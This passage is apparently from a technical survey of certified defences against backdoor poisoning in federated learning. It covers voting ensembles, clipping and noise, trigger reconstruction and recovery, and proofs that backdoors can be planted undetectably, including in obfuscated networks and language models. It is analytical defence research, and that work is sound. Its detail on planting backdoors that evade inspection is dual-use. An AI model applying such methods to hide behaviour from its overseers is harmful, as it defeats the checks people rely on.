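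Both papers measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote gets right with a radius of at least $m$. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues reached 88% with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious and groups of ten. About 18% of such groups contain a malicious client, so the top label must lead the runner-up by about 37 percentage points for an input to be certified. *FLCert*, with 500 disjoint groups, reached 81% against 100 malicious clients when the data were spread evenly, and 74% when clients' data differed.

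Dividing the clients into more groups raises the number of malicious clients that the vote can tolerate, but each model then learns from fewer clients and is less accurate even without an attack. Clients don't necessarily do more work, because each one trains in a single group and small groups converge quickly. In the digit experiments, a group needed fewer than 100 rounds, compared with roughly 1,000 for a single model trained by everyone. But the server has to store 500 models and run them all for each prediction.

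### The ceiling on a unanimous vote

A unanimous vote has a limited radius too. If all 100 models say "stop", the radius is 50, or 49 if "stop" would lose a tie, and 50 clients are only 5% of 1,000. In general the radius can't exceed $N/2$. With $s = n/N$ clients per group, the largest attacker fraction that disjoint groups can ever certify is therefore

$$\frac{N/2}{n} = \frac{1}{2s}.$$

This reaches one half only when $s = 1$, where each client trains alone and learns nothing from the others' data. Overlapping groups do a little better because several malicious clients often land in the same group, where the extra ones add no influence, but they reach the same limit.

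| Clients per group | Ceiling with disjoint groups | Ceiling with overlapping random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.4% |

The second formula assumes many clients. In a test on phone-sensor data from 30 people, with random groups of two, *FLCert* still certified some inputs with 8 malicious clients, the most that the formula allows for 30 clients.

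These ceilings are more restrictive in large systems, because the radius depends on the number of models, not the number of clients. For next-word prediction, *FLCert* divided 80,000 Reddit users into 500 groups. The radius can't exceed 250 clients, about 0.3% of the total, and certifying 10% would take at least 16,000 models. The paper also points out that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones, so an attacker may find it easy to add clients.

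Making the groups smaller would raise the ceiling but weaken privacy. In a group of two, secure aggregation gives little protection, because each member can subtract its own update from the group's total to obtain the other's.

*FLCert* shows that its certified radius, the number of malicious clients it is proven to tolerate, is the largest that can be proved from the votes alone. For any larger number, some training method would produce the same clean votes and let the attack succeed or force a tie. This result covers overlapping groups under a mild condition on the estimated shares. Proving a larger radius would require facts about the training method or the task, and the paper lists not using them as a limitation.

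The other way to improve the result is to win the votes by larger margins. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, August 2026) does this for clients whose data differ sharply, for example when some hold only the digits 0 and 1 and others only 2 and 3. Random groups may then lack whole classes, and if similar clients are grouped together, no model learns to tell a 1 from a 2. Instead, the server has every client train for one pass, uses the updates to guess which clients have similar data, and spreads each kind of client across the groups. This tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping did.

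The certificate still requires a lead of $2m$ votes against $m$ malicious clients, and the new grouping weakens its proof. When hashed IDs determine the groups, an attacker cannot move honest clients between them. In CARVY-FL the groups depend on the updates clients send, so a malicious client could in principle move honest clients between groups and change more than one vote. Nakada and colleagues assume that each malicious client affects at most one group, and say their attack experiments only partly address where malicious clients end up.

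### Clipping, noise and a prescribed attack

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single global model instead of hundreds. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, then clips the model by scaling down all its weights together if their norm exceeds a limit $\rho$. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight before sending the model out again. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions.

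The proof compares the model the clients produced with the one they would have produced without the attack. It bounds how far apart the two can be after noise is added, then shows that if they are close enough, a label that clearly wins the vote among copies of one also wins among copies of the other.

The certified quantity here is the size of the trigger, $\|\delta\|$, the length of the change that the attacker makes to each poisoned example. If all $R$ malicious clients are alike, the bound of Xie and colleagues simplifies to

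$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,q\,L}\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{2\,\Pi}} .$$

In the denominator, $p$ is each malicious client's weight in the average, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the client scales up its update, $\tau$ is its number of local training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $q$ is the poisoned share of its training examples, and $L$ measures how sensitive training is to changes in the data. $K$ grows with the winning label's lead. $\Pi$ accounts for the honest rounds after the attack and is at most 1.

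Doubling the number of malicious clients, the poisoned share, or the scaling factor halves the trigger size that the method can certify. When all clients have equal weight, $R\,p$ is the attacker fraction. The bound is then one-tenth as large at 100% as at 10%, but still above zero. The theorem states no upper limit on $R$, so formally it gives a certificate even when every client is malicious.

This is possible because the theorem assumes a specific attack. All the malicious clients attack once, in the same round. They add a pattern to a fixed share of their examples, train normally on the result and scale up their updates. They train honestly in every other round. A real attacker need not behave this way, and *FLCert* objects that a single client can break the certificate by changing its data arbitrarily. When that paper placed no restrictions on malicious clients' behaviour, CRFL's certified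 accuracy was zero with one malicious client.

The theorem also requires a convex loss, which means roughly that any minimum training finds is the best one. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, so Xie and colleagues ran their main tests with logistic regression, a model with one layer of weights, on digits, handwritten characters and loan records. More noise gave a larger radius and lower accuracy. The researchers suggest extending the analysis to attacks repeated at regular intervals, and to edge-case backdoors by treating the whole image as the manipulation. That is a much larger change than a sticker, so the radius would have to be much larger to cover it.

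The timing of the attack has less effect than the formula suggests. Each honest round multiplies $\Pi$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls within $\rho/\sigma$ of zero, so in theory the radius grows without limit as training continues. With the method's default values, $\rho = 15$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the ratio is 1,500 and the factor is practically 1. Xie and colleagues found that more rounds did not enlarge the largest radius and attribute this to numerical issues, but at that ratio extra rounds would make no visible difference even with exact arithmetic. To bring the factor down to 0.95, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight would have to be about half the maximum norm allowed for the whole weight vector, which would leave little of the model intact.

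### Proofs that depend on reconstructing the trigger

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) relies on the knowledge that a small patch shouldn't change what an image shows, which is the kind of outside knowledge the two-worlds argument excludes. Each honest client searches for small patches that make the current global model misclassify the client's images. If the model has a backdoor, the attacker's trigger is likely to resemble one of these patches. The client adds the patches to copies of its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on both the patched and the clean images. The server averages the updates as usual, and the finished system gives no answer when the model's confidence is low.

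The proof covers one server, one honest client and one malicious client, who train a single-layer model. Let $\epsilon$ be the difference between the patch that the honest client reconstructs and the real trigger. The theorem gives a threshold $\alpha$ such that, if no entry of $\epsilon$ is larger than $\alpha$, the defence does not lower the model's loss on backdoored examples. A second inequality limits how much the loss on clean examples can rise.

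The proof holds without an honest majority, since half of the clients in this setting are malicious. But it depends on the quality of the reconstruction, which the defender can't check because measuring $\epsilon$ requires the real trigger. The conclusion is also weaker than "provable" in the paper's title suggests. Zhang and colleagues infer that the attack success rate must fall, but the inequality still holds if the loss stays the same, and it doesn't bound the success rate that remains. In the formula, the whole difference between the two runs comes from the honest client's extra training, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics in response. The paper reports that FLIP still works in most cases in experiments with such an attacker.

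The method covers only fixed patches. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work triggers that look like reflections, combine ordinary objects, or alter an image's style or other learned features. Edge-case backdoors have no patch to reconstruct.

In experiments, FLIP also weakened attacks outside the setting its theorem covers. With 4 malicious clients among the 10 in every round, it cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.7% to 22.9%, while accuracy fell from 77.8% to 71.3%. On MNIST, the success rate fell from 100% to 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues write that all nine competing defences failed in this setting, but in their results Krum held the attack to 0.14% on MNIST with higher accuracy than FLIP. On CIFAR-10, Krum also kept the success rate below FLIP's, but reduced accuracy to 40%. In the theorem's two-client setting, FLIP cut the success rate under repeated attacks from 63.8%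 to 4.9%.

### A certificate for any backdoored model

One certificate, from *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), requires no assumption about the clients. The paper studies models that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A graph can represent a molecule's atoms and bonds or a bank customer's transactions. The trigger is a small pattern of nodes and edges that the attacker inserts into a graph.

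Their defence starts from a finished model that may already contain a backdoor and applies the voting idea to the input. A hash function divides the test graph into $T$ pieces, 30 by default, so that each edge and each node's features go into exactly one piece. The same model classifies every piece, and the most common label wins. Changing one edge or one node's features affects one piece and therefore one vote. The earlier derivation then carries over, with pieces of the input in place of groups of clients:

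$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $T_y$ and $T_z$ are the votes for the top two labels and $m^*$ is now the number of nodes and edges that a trigger may change.

This proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so it holds for any fraction of malicious clients. The trigger can have any shape and location, and the guarantee is deterministic. Of these certificates, this one comes closest to certified backdoor removal under the stronger meaning of "without assumptions on the attacker fraction".

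The method is useful only if the model classifies fragments well, and results varied. On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, where normal accuracy was 73%, the method certified 44% of test graphs against any trigger that changed up to 13 nodes and edges. With 50 pieces instead of 30, it certified 58%. On some other datasets, the certified share was far below normal accuracy. Training the model further on fragments from honest clients' graphs improved results on small, sparse graphs but worsened them on large, dense ones.

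Yang and colleagues also report that their own attack never succeeded against the defence, which they call a certified backdoor accuracy of zero. The theorem behind that figure determines whether the vote returns the attacker's label for a particular backdoored graph. The zero therefore describes the graphs they generated and doesn't bound other attacks.

The certificate compares the model's answer on a graph with its answer on the same graph after someone inserts a trigger, and both answers come from the same suspect model. If malicious clients trained the model to misclassify some rare kind of natural graph, no trigger is needed, and the certificate protects the wrong answer from triggers. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on ordinary graphs either. In the experiments, certified accuracy hardly changed as the share of malicious clients varied between 10 and 30%, but a model trained only by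 attackers could be useless even though the theorem would still apply to it.

### Recovery after the malicious clients are known

If the server knows which clients are malicious, it can discard the model and retrain with the remaining clients. This removes the malicious clients' influence completely at any attacker fraction below 100%, but it takes a lot of computation. Federated unlearning methods aim to remove particular clients' influence from a model with less computation.

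*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, called Crab. During training, the server keeps a record of the rounds in which the model changed most and of the clients that contributed most to those rounds. In the experiments, this record took about 42% of the storage a complete one would need. Once someone has identified the malicious clients, the server goes back to the latest stored model that they had little influence on. The remaining clients train from there, and their new updates set the direction of each step while the stored updates set its length.

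The theorem bounds the distance between the recovered model $\tilde M_r$, after $r$ rounds, and a model $M_\tau$ retrained for $\tau$ rounds:

$$\|\tilde M_r - M_\tau\| \le \sqrt{\eta\Big[\big(F(\tilde M_0)-F(M^*)\big)(r+\tau) + \tfrac{L}{2}\,\eta^2 G^2\,(rS+\tau)\Big]} .$$

$F$ is the loss, $\tilde M_0$ the starting model, $M^*$ the best possible model and $\eta$ the learning rate. $L$ and $G$ limit how sharply the loss and the weights can change, and $S$ depends on how much the method stretches the honest updates.

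The bound is a weak certificate against backdoors. It grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't show that the two models converge. It also limits the distance between weights, which reveals little about how the models behave on rare inputs. The theorem assumes that both procedures start from the same model, but Crab starts from one that the malicious clients have already slightly influenced, while complete retraining would start afresh. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rolling back to a more recent model often loosens the bound.

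Their tests included runs in which half of the 20 clients were malicious. These runs don't conflict with the limits on the attacker fraction, because the server was told which clients to exclude. Without that information, it might have excluded the honest half and recovered the attacker's model.

### Unchanged predictions and correct ones

Most of these certificates guarantee that an attack doesn't change a prediction, not that the prediction is right. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) makes this explicit in its definition of a certifying learner, which returns a label and the number of poisoned examples that the label can withstand. That number has to be valid even if the label is wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, point out that a learner that always answers "no" satisfies this definition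 against an attacker of any size.

The difference matters for rare inputs. Suppose three honest and three malicious clients out of 1,000 have photographed a particular road sign, and the clients are divided into 100 groups. At least 94 groups contain none of the six. If the sign resembles a stop sign, those 94 models will vote "stop", and the certified radius is at least 43. This certificate is valid even if the sign means "yield" and the certified answer is wrong. The three attackers have no influence on the result, but neither do the three honest clients who had the correct label.

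Balcan and colleagues define a stronger kind of certificate. For each input $x$, a robustly reliable learner returns a label $y$ and a level $\eta$, and guarantees that $y$ is correct unless the attacker has corrupted more than a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples. The proof also assumes that some rule in a known class $\mathcal{H}$ labels all the clean data perfectly.

If the attacker changed at most a share $\eta$ of the examples, the true rule still fits all the others, so its error on the observed data is at most $\eta$. If every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ with error up to $\eta$ gives $x$ the same label, that label must be right. To compute the level, the learner therefore finds, for each possible label, the rule with the lowest error that gives $x$ that label, and compares these errors.

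Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. The best rule that calls a certain sign "stop" gets 10 of them wrong, and the best rule that calls it "yield" gets 60 wrong. The learner answers "stop" with a level of 5.9%, or 59 examples, because if "yield" were correct, the true rule would disagree with at least 60 examples, and the attacker would have had to change all of them.

The learner computes the level from the data, so the attacker's share doesn't have to be known in advance. The definition also allows levels above one half. This can happen when only a few simple rules are possible and nearly all the data agree, since only an attacker who had changed most of the examples could have produced such data. The guarantee is still conditional, so a reader who sees 5.9% and has no idea how many examples were poisoned can't tell whether the answer is right. An attacker can also lower the level,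 and the learner then abstains or gives an answer without any guarantee.

For edge-case backdoors, the level is almost always tiny, because a flexible class such as neural networks usually contains a rule that fits everything except the rare input and others like it. If 3 training examples in 1,000 show the sign, a rule that gets only those three wrong has an error of 0.3%, so the level has to be lower than that. If no example shows it, the learner has to abstain. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other learner can do better, because on any input where the low-error rules disagree, an attacker can make the wrong one look as plausible as the right one.

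This method would be hard to use in federated learning as it stands. It has to find the best rule in the class for each label of each input, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. Balcan and colleagues' efficient version is for rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary, and it needs well-behaved data. The guarantee also depends on the number of poisoned examples, but the server never sees the examples, and a single malicious client can poison as many of its own as it likes. When no rule fits the clean data perfectly, the guarantee weakens, and the learner can be wrong if every low-error rule is wrong too.

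### Dropping the cap on malicious clients in 2025 and 2026

Every certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to cap the number of malicious clients, restrict how they can attack, or give the server something besides client updates. Recent methods that tolerate a malicious majority give the server something it can trust. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) requires only an honest server with a trusted dataset and one honest client, and the server doesn't have to know how many of the other clients are malicious. The paper proves a bound on how far the model's loss can be from the best achievable, but like other bounds on average loss, it doesn't rule out a backdoor on rare inputs.

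*EnCAgg* (May 2026) clusters clients' updates using a few updates known to be honest, so it doesn't rely on an honest majority. It remained accurate in tests with up to 80% malicious clients, but those tests used particular attacks on the model's overall performance, not backdoors.

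## Can inspecting the finished model rule out a backdoor?

A server that can't trust its clients could examine only the finished model. The server has all of the global model's weights and can run the model on any input. If a test could use this access to establish that the model has no backdoor, the attacker fraction wouldn't matter.

Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for several kinds of network no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to every weight. These proofs assume the attacker produces the whole model, or at least the random numbers used to create it. A malicious client has less control, and none of the papers discussed below proves the result for a client whose updates pass through an aggregation rule.

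In federated learning, the argument goes back to *Attack of the Tails*. Besides its edge-case experiments, the paper has a theorem about where backdoored models lie and two propositions about how hard they are to find.

### Backdoored weights near clean ones

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Even models that nobody has tampered with commonly have adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues prove that if a network has them, then under one condition some weights close to its own contain a backdoor.

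The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Each weight matrix $W_l$ has norm at most 1, so no layer can enlarge a change in its input. Let $D$ be a set of ordinary examples that the network classifies correctly, and $D_{\text{edge}}$ a set of rare inputs with labels the attacker has chosen. Every rare input $x$ has an altered version $x+\varepsilon(x)$, less than $\varepsilon$ away, that already gets the attacker's label. The proof changes one layer $l$ so that the network gives $x$ the output it previously gave $x+\varepsilon(x)$. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the values that reach layer $l$ when the input is $x$.

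1. For ordinary inputs, the new matrix must give the old result: $W'_l x^{(l)} = W_l x^{(l)}$.
2. For rare inputs, it must give the result that the altered input used to give: $W'_l x^{(l)} = W_l (x+\varepsilon(x))^{(l)}$.
3. The later layers stay the same, so ordinary inputs keep their labels and rare inputs get the attacker's.
4. These equations are linear in $W'_l$. They have a solution if the vectors $x^{(l)}$ for all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix $X_l$ with these vectors as its rows then has full row rank. Among the solutions, the proof takes the one closest to $W_l$.

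The size of the change is at most

$$\|W_l - W'_l\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l},$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of rare inputs and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of $X_l$, which is near zero when the vectors are almost dependent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 rare inputs, the bound is 0.1 if $\rho_l$ is 10, and 2 if $\rho_l$ is 0.5. A change of size 1 is enough to erase the layer completely, so in the second case the new weights needn't be close to the old ones at all.

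For example, a neuron with two inputs and weights 0.5 and 0.2 produces 0.5 for an ordinary image that reaches it as (1, 0) and 0.2 for a rare image that reaches it as (0, 1). If an altered version of the rare image produces 0.3, raising the second weight to 0.3 makes the unaltered version produce 0.3 too, without changing the ordinary image's output. But if the rare image had reached the neuron as (0.9, 0.1), which is close to the ordinary image, raising its output by the same 0.1 without changing the ordinary image's output would have required adding 1 to the second weight. A lower bound in the theorem generalizes this example, and it gives an attacker one reason to choose inputs that are unlike the ordinary data.

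The independence condition is hard to meet because at most $d$ vectors with $d$ entries can be independent, so the layer must be at least as wide as the number of examples. In the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the final fully connected layer takes 512 inputs, while the training set has 50,000 images. In the public reviews of the paper by Wang and colleagues, one reviewer doubted that the condition holds in practice, because the activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated.

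When the equations are independent, they have a solution whatever is on the right-hand side, so an attacker who wants planes labelled "truck" could copy the network's response to an ordinary truck instead of its response to an adversarial example. Backdoored weights therefore exist even if the network has no adversarial examples close by. Small adversarial perturbations only bring those weights closer to the original ones.

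Wang and colleagues conclude that certifying robustness to backdoors is at least as hard as certifying robustness to adversarial examples, which remains a major open problem. Their conclusion follows if a robust model is defined as one with no backdoored weights near it. A certificate of removal, however, applies to the weights the server has, and it only has to show that a trigger succeeds no more often than it would on a clean model. Clean models also have adversarial examples, so a server could meet this standard without eliminating them.

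The theorem shows that backdoored weights exist, but it doesn't involve clients, so it doesn't show that a minority of them can steer training towards those weights. Suppose the nearest backdoored weights are 0.1 away, ten equally weighted clients take part in each round, and the server limits every update to size 0.5. One attacker can move the model by at most 0.05 per round, so it needs at least two rounds, during which the nine honest clients may pull the model elsewhere. The evidence that attackers can succeed despite the honest clients' updates comes from the edge-case experiments.

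### Comparing a model with a perfect reference

The first proposition assumes the server knows far more than it really would. The server has a reference function $g$ with the right answer for every input, and must determine whether the trained network $f$ ever differs from $g$ on inputs between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and computer scientists generally believe no such algorithm exists.

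The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network $f$. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of $m$ conditions such as "a or b or not c". In the network, an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. One part of the network computes 1 for each satisfied condition and 0 for each unsatisfied one. The last unit adds these up, subtracts $m-1$ and replaces a negative result with zero. With three conditions, satisfying all of them gives 3 − 2 = 1, and satisfying two gives 2 − 2 = 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't make the output positive when the puzzle has no solution, because rounding them in the right direction never lowers the output. If $g$ is zero everywhere, $f$ differs from $g$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

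NP-hardness rules out only an efficient method that gives the right answer for every network. The hard networks in this proof encode logic puzzles, and networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier to check. The problem is also stricter than backdoor detection, since a clean model that makes a single mistake differs from $g$. A server that already had $g$ would also have no reason to train $f$.

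### Backdoors in very small regions

The second proposition is about searches that follow a model's gradients. Wang and colleagues state that, for data uniform over $[0,1]^n$, two networks can differ only in a region whose share of the space shrinks exponentially with $n$. A gradient-based search would almost certainly miss the difference.

The printed proof contains an error. It compares a network that outputs zero everywhere with

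$$g(x) = \max\Big(\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}-\frac12,\;0\Big),$$

which is positive when the average of the inputs is above one half. The paper puts the size of this region at no more than $e^{-n/2}$, citing Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its expected value. But the expected value here is exactly one half, so the region covers half of the space. The full proof in the appendix repeats the mistake. A threshold of three quarters repairs it, because the average then has to exceed its expected value by a quarter:

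$$\Pr\Big[\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}\ge\frac34\Big] \;\le\; e^{-2n(1/4)^2} = e^{-n/8}.$$

For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, $n$ is 784 and the bound is about $3\times10^{-43}$. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues describe the region only as "vanishingly small", but the original, stronger statement is true with the new threshold.

Outside the region, both networks output zero and have zero gradient, so a gradient-based search that starts there has no direction to follow. This protects the backdoor only from that kind of search. Anyone who reads the weights of $g$ can immediately see that its output is largest when every input is 1.

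The assumption of uniform data is also unrealistic. Random pixel values almost never look like a photograph, so natural images fill a tiny part of the space, and a region's size is a poor guide to how often real inputs fall in it. One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked how strong the uniform assumption was, and another asked whether the rare inputs in the experiments were really exponentially rare.

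### Seeing the answers or seeing the weights

Later results cover typical models instead of the worst case, and all efficient tests instead of only gradient searches. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

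A backdoor is undetectable if no test of a stated kind can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Let a test $T$ output 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|,$$

where $\tilde h$ comes from the attacker's training and $h$ from honest training. A test that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02. Undetectability means that the advantage tends to zero for every efficient test as the models grow.

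In the black-box setting, an inspector can only run the model and look at its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Without the attacker's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so testing more inputs doesn't help. Reading the weights does help, because the logic for checking signatures is explicit in the network and easy to discover, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

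The white-box version gives the test everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger result for two simple kinds of model:

- Random Fourier feature models pass the input through a fixed layer of random cosine functions and train only the layer after it. Undetectability rests on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem about finding hidden structure in random data. It is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and also underlie newer encryption standards.
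- For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, undetectability rests on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of noticing that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction.

In both cases the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the attacker later reveals those numbers.

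In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first of these using only standard numerical libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but this result covers only the tests they ran. The guarantee that other methods would also fail depends on the proof that links detection to lattice problems, which they did not attempt to reproduce.

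### Why a certificate would have to reject clean models

Undetectability limits certification as well as detection. Suppose an efficient procedure inspects a model's weights and certifies 95% of clean models of one of these kinds. If no efficient test can distinguish clean models from backdoored ones with an advantage above 0.01, the procedure must also certify at least 94% of the backdoored models. A procedure that never certified a backdoored model would have to reject at least 99% of clean ones.

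Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar argument about adversarial examples, starting from a hypothetical training method whose models have none. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such models, then there is a model in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient procedure can distinguish from a perfectly robust one.

These arguments apply only to procedures that accept or reject a model as it is, not to those that change the model or how the server uses it. For example, the voting certificate for graphs holds for backdoored models and doesn't require identifying them. Goldwasser and colleagues call for more research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

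### Obfuscated and pre-trained networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover only shallow models with random weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to networks of any depth and any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods or training data.

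The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which would make any two programs of the same size and behaviour indistinguishable once obfuscated. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for this obfuscation, but they are far too slow for practical use. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated model, so it applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, and few do. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the attack to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in text, and they think a white-box result for every training method is unlikely.

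Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Their proof uses sparse PCA, which asks whether a set of $t$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions came from the first or the second of these distributions:

$$\mathcal N(0, I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal N(0, I_d+\theta\, v v^{\top}).$$

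In the second, the data vary slightly more along a hidden direction $v$ with only $k$ non-zero entries. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ grows more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. With 10,000 dimensions, $v$ would have at most about 100 non-zero entries.

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable needs a distribution of clean models for comparison. Random networks have an obvious one, but a pre-trained network is a single set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with the original plus random noise. They assume the original classifier's top-scoring label leads the others by enough that the noise never changes it, so the noisy copy outputs the same labels as the original and counts as clean. Distinguishing the backdoored model from the noisy copy is then at least as hard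 as sparse PCA.

Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy isn't the original model and that training wouldn't naturally produce its weights. They add that the proof requires ReLU activations, which many newer networks don't use. The first objection matters for certificates because the theorem doesn't rule out a test that detects the added noise and rejects the model for that reason alone.

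On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5 to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the architecture. Over nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, although in theory the noisy copy should be exactly as accurate as the original. Anyone who knew the original's accuracy and had enough labelled images could notice a drop of 8 points. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't guarantee that this simple check will miss a backdoor in a network of a particular size.

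Eggen and colleagues tested their own attack on trained networks, using a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. They show that detecting it amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that this is infeasible in practice. They also claim that a network which has learned to separate two classes already contains internal directions that an attacker can use, so a backdoor may only require finding and strengthening one of them. This fits the earlier finding that some optimised triggers work on clean models more than half the time. If they are right, the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one is partly a matter of degree.

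### Tests with unlimited computing power

All of these guarantees would fail if someone found a fast algorithm for the underlying problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a form of undetectability without this weakness. It bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs.

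Their networks can be deep but must meet three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values. The remaining layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like pixel values. For such networks, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million inputs into 100 values, this is 0.01. The result is nearly the best possible, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test with an advantage of about this size.

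The key lets an attacker turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output. This is weaker than the usual kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker choose a label. In the paper's demonstration, a heavily altered picture of a boot has nearly the same internal representation as the original. An attacker could use such pairs to cause false matches or evade a filter. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find any pair nearly as close, though this part of the theorem does depend on lattice problems being hard.

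Honestly trained models of this kind contain such pairs too. A random matrix that compresses its inputs enough almost certainly has them, but they are too hard to find. The attacker's model differs only in that the attacker generated the matrix together with a pair, and so knows one. Inspecting the weights can't show whether anyone knows a pair. If the model only had to be as good as a clean one, there would also be nothing to remove.

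The random Fourier feature construction of 2022 has a related problem. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is undetectable, but by this measure it gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

The experiments with statistical undetectability are small. The demonstration compresses 784 pixels into 256 values, for which $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance to future work. In a separate test on single layers, the key produced collisions roughly a billion times closer than the best of three search algorithms found. Those backdoors were stronger than the theorem covers, and a test with unlimited time could detect them. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient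 test could, but they haven't proved it.

### From controlling a model to controlling a client

In each of these results, the attacker controls something that a client in federated learning normally doesn't.

| Result | Networks covered | Undetectability rests on | The attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Digital signatures | The finished model |
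| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of shallow random network | Lattice problems or sparse PCA | The random numbers used in training |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network obfuscated before release | One-way functions and obfuscation | The finished model |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA and a noisy reference model | The finished weights |
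| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer | A conjecture | Training and the finished weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No hardness assumption | The random first layer |

A federated server usually chooses the architecture and the starting weights. In the white-box results for random networks, the backdoor is in a layer of random weights that training doesn't change. If the server generates this layer itself and ignores any updates to it, clients can't tamper with it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for outsourced training, in which the customer supplies the random numbers and the trainer proves that it followed the algorithm. The black-box construction adds signature-checking logic to the network, but a client can only change the weights of an architecture it didn't choose. An obfuscated network would also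 be conspicuous if nobody else in the system used obfuscation.

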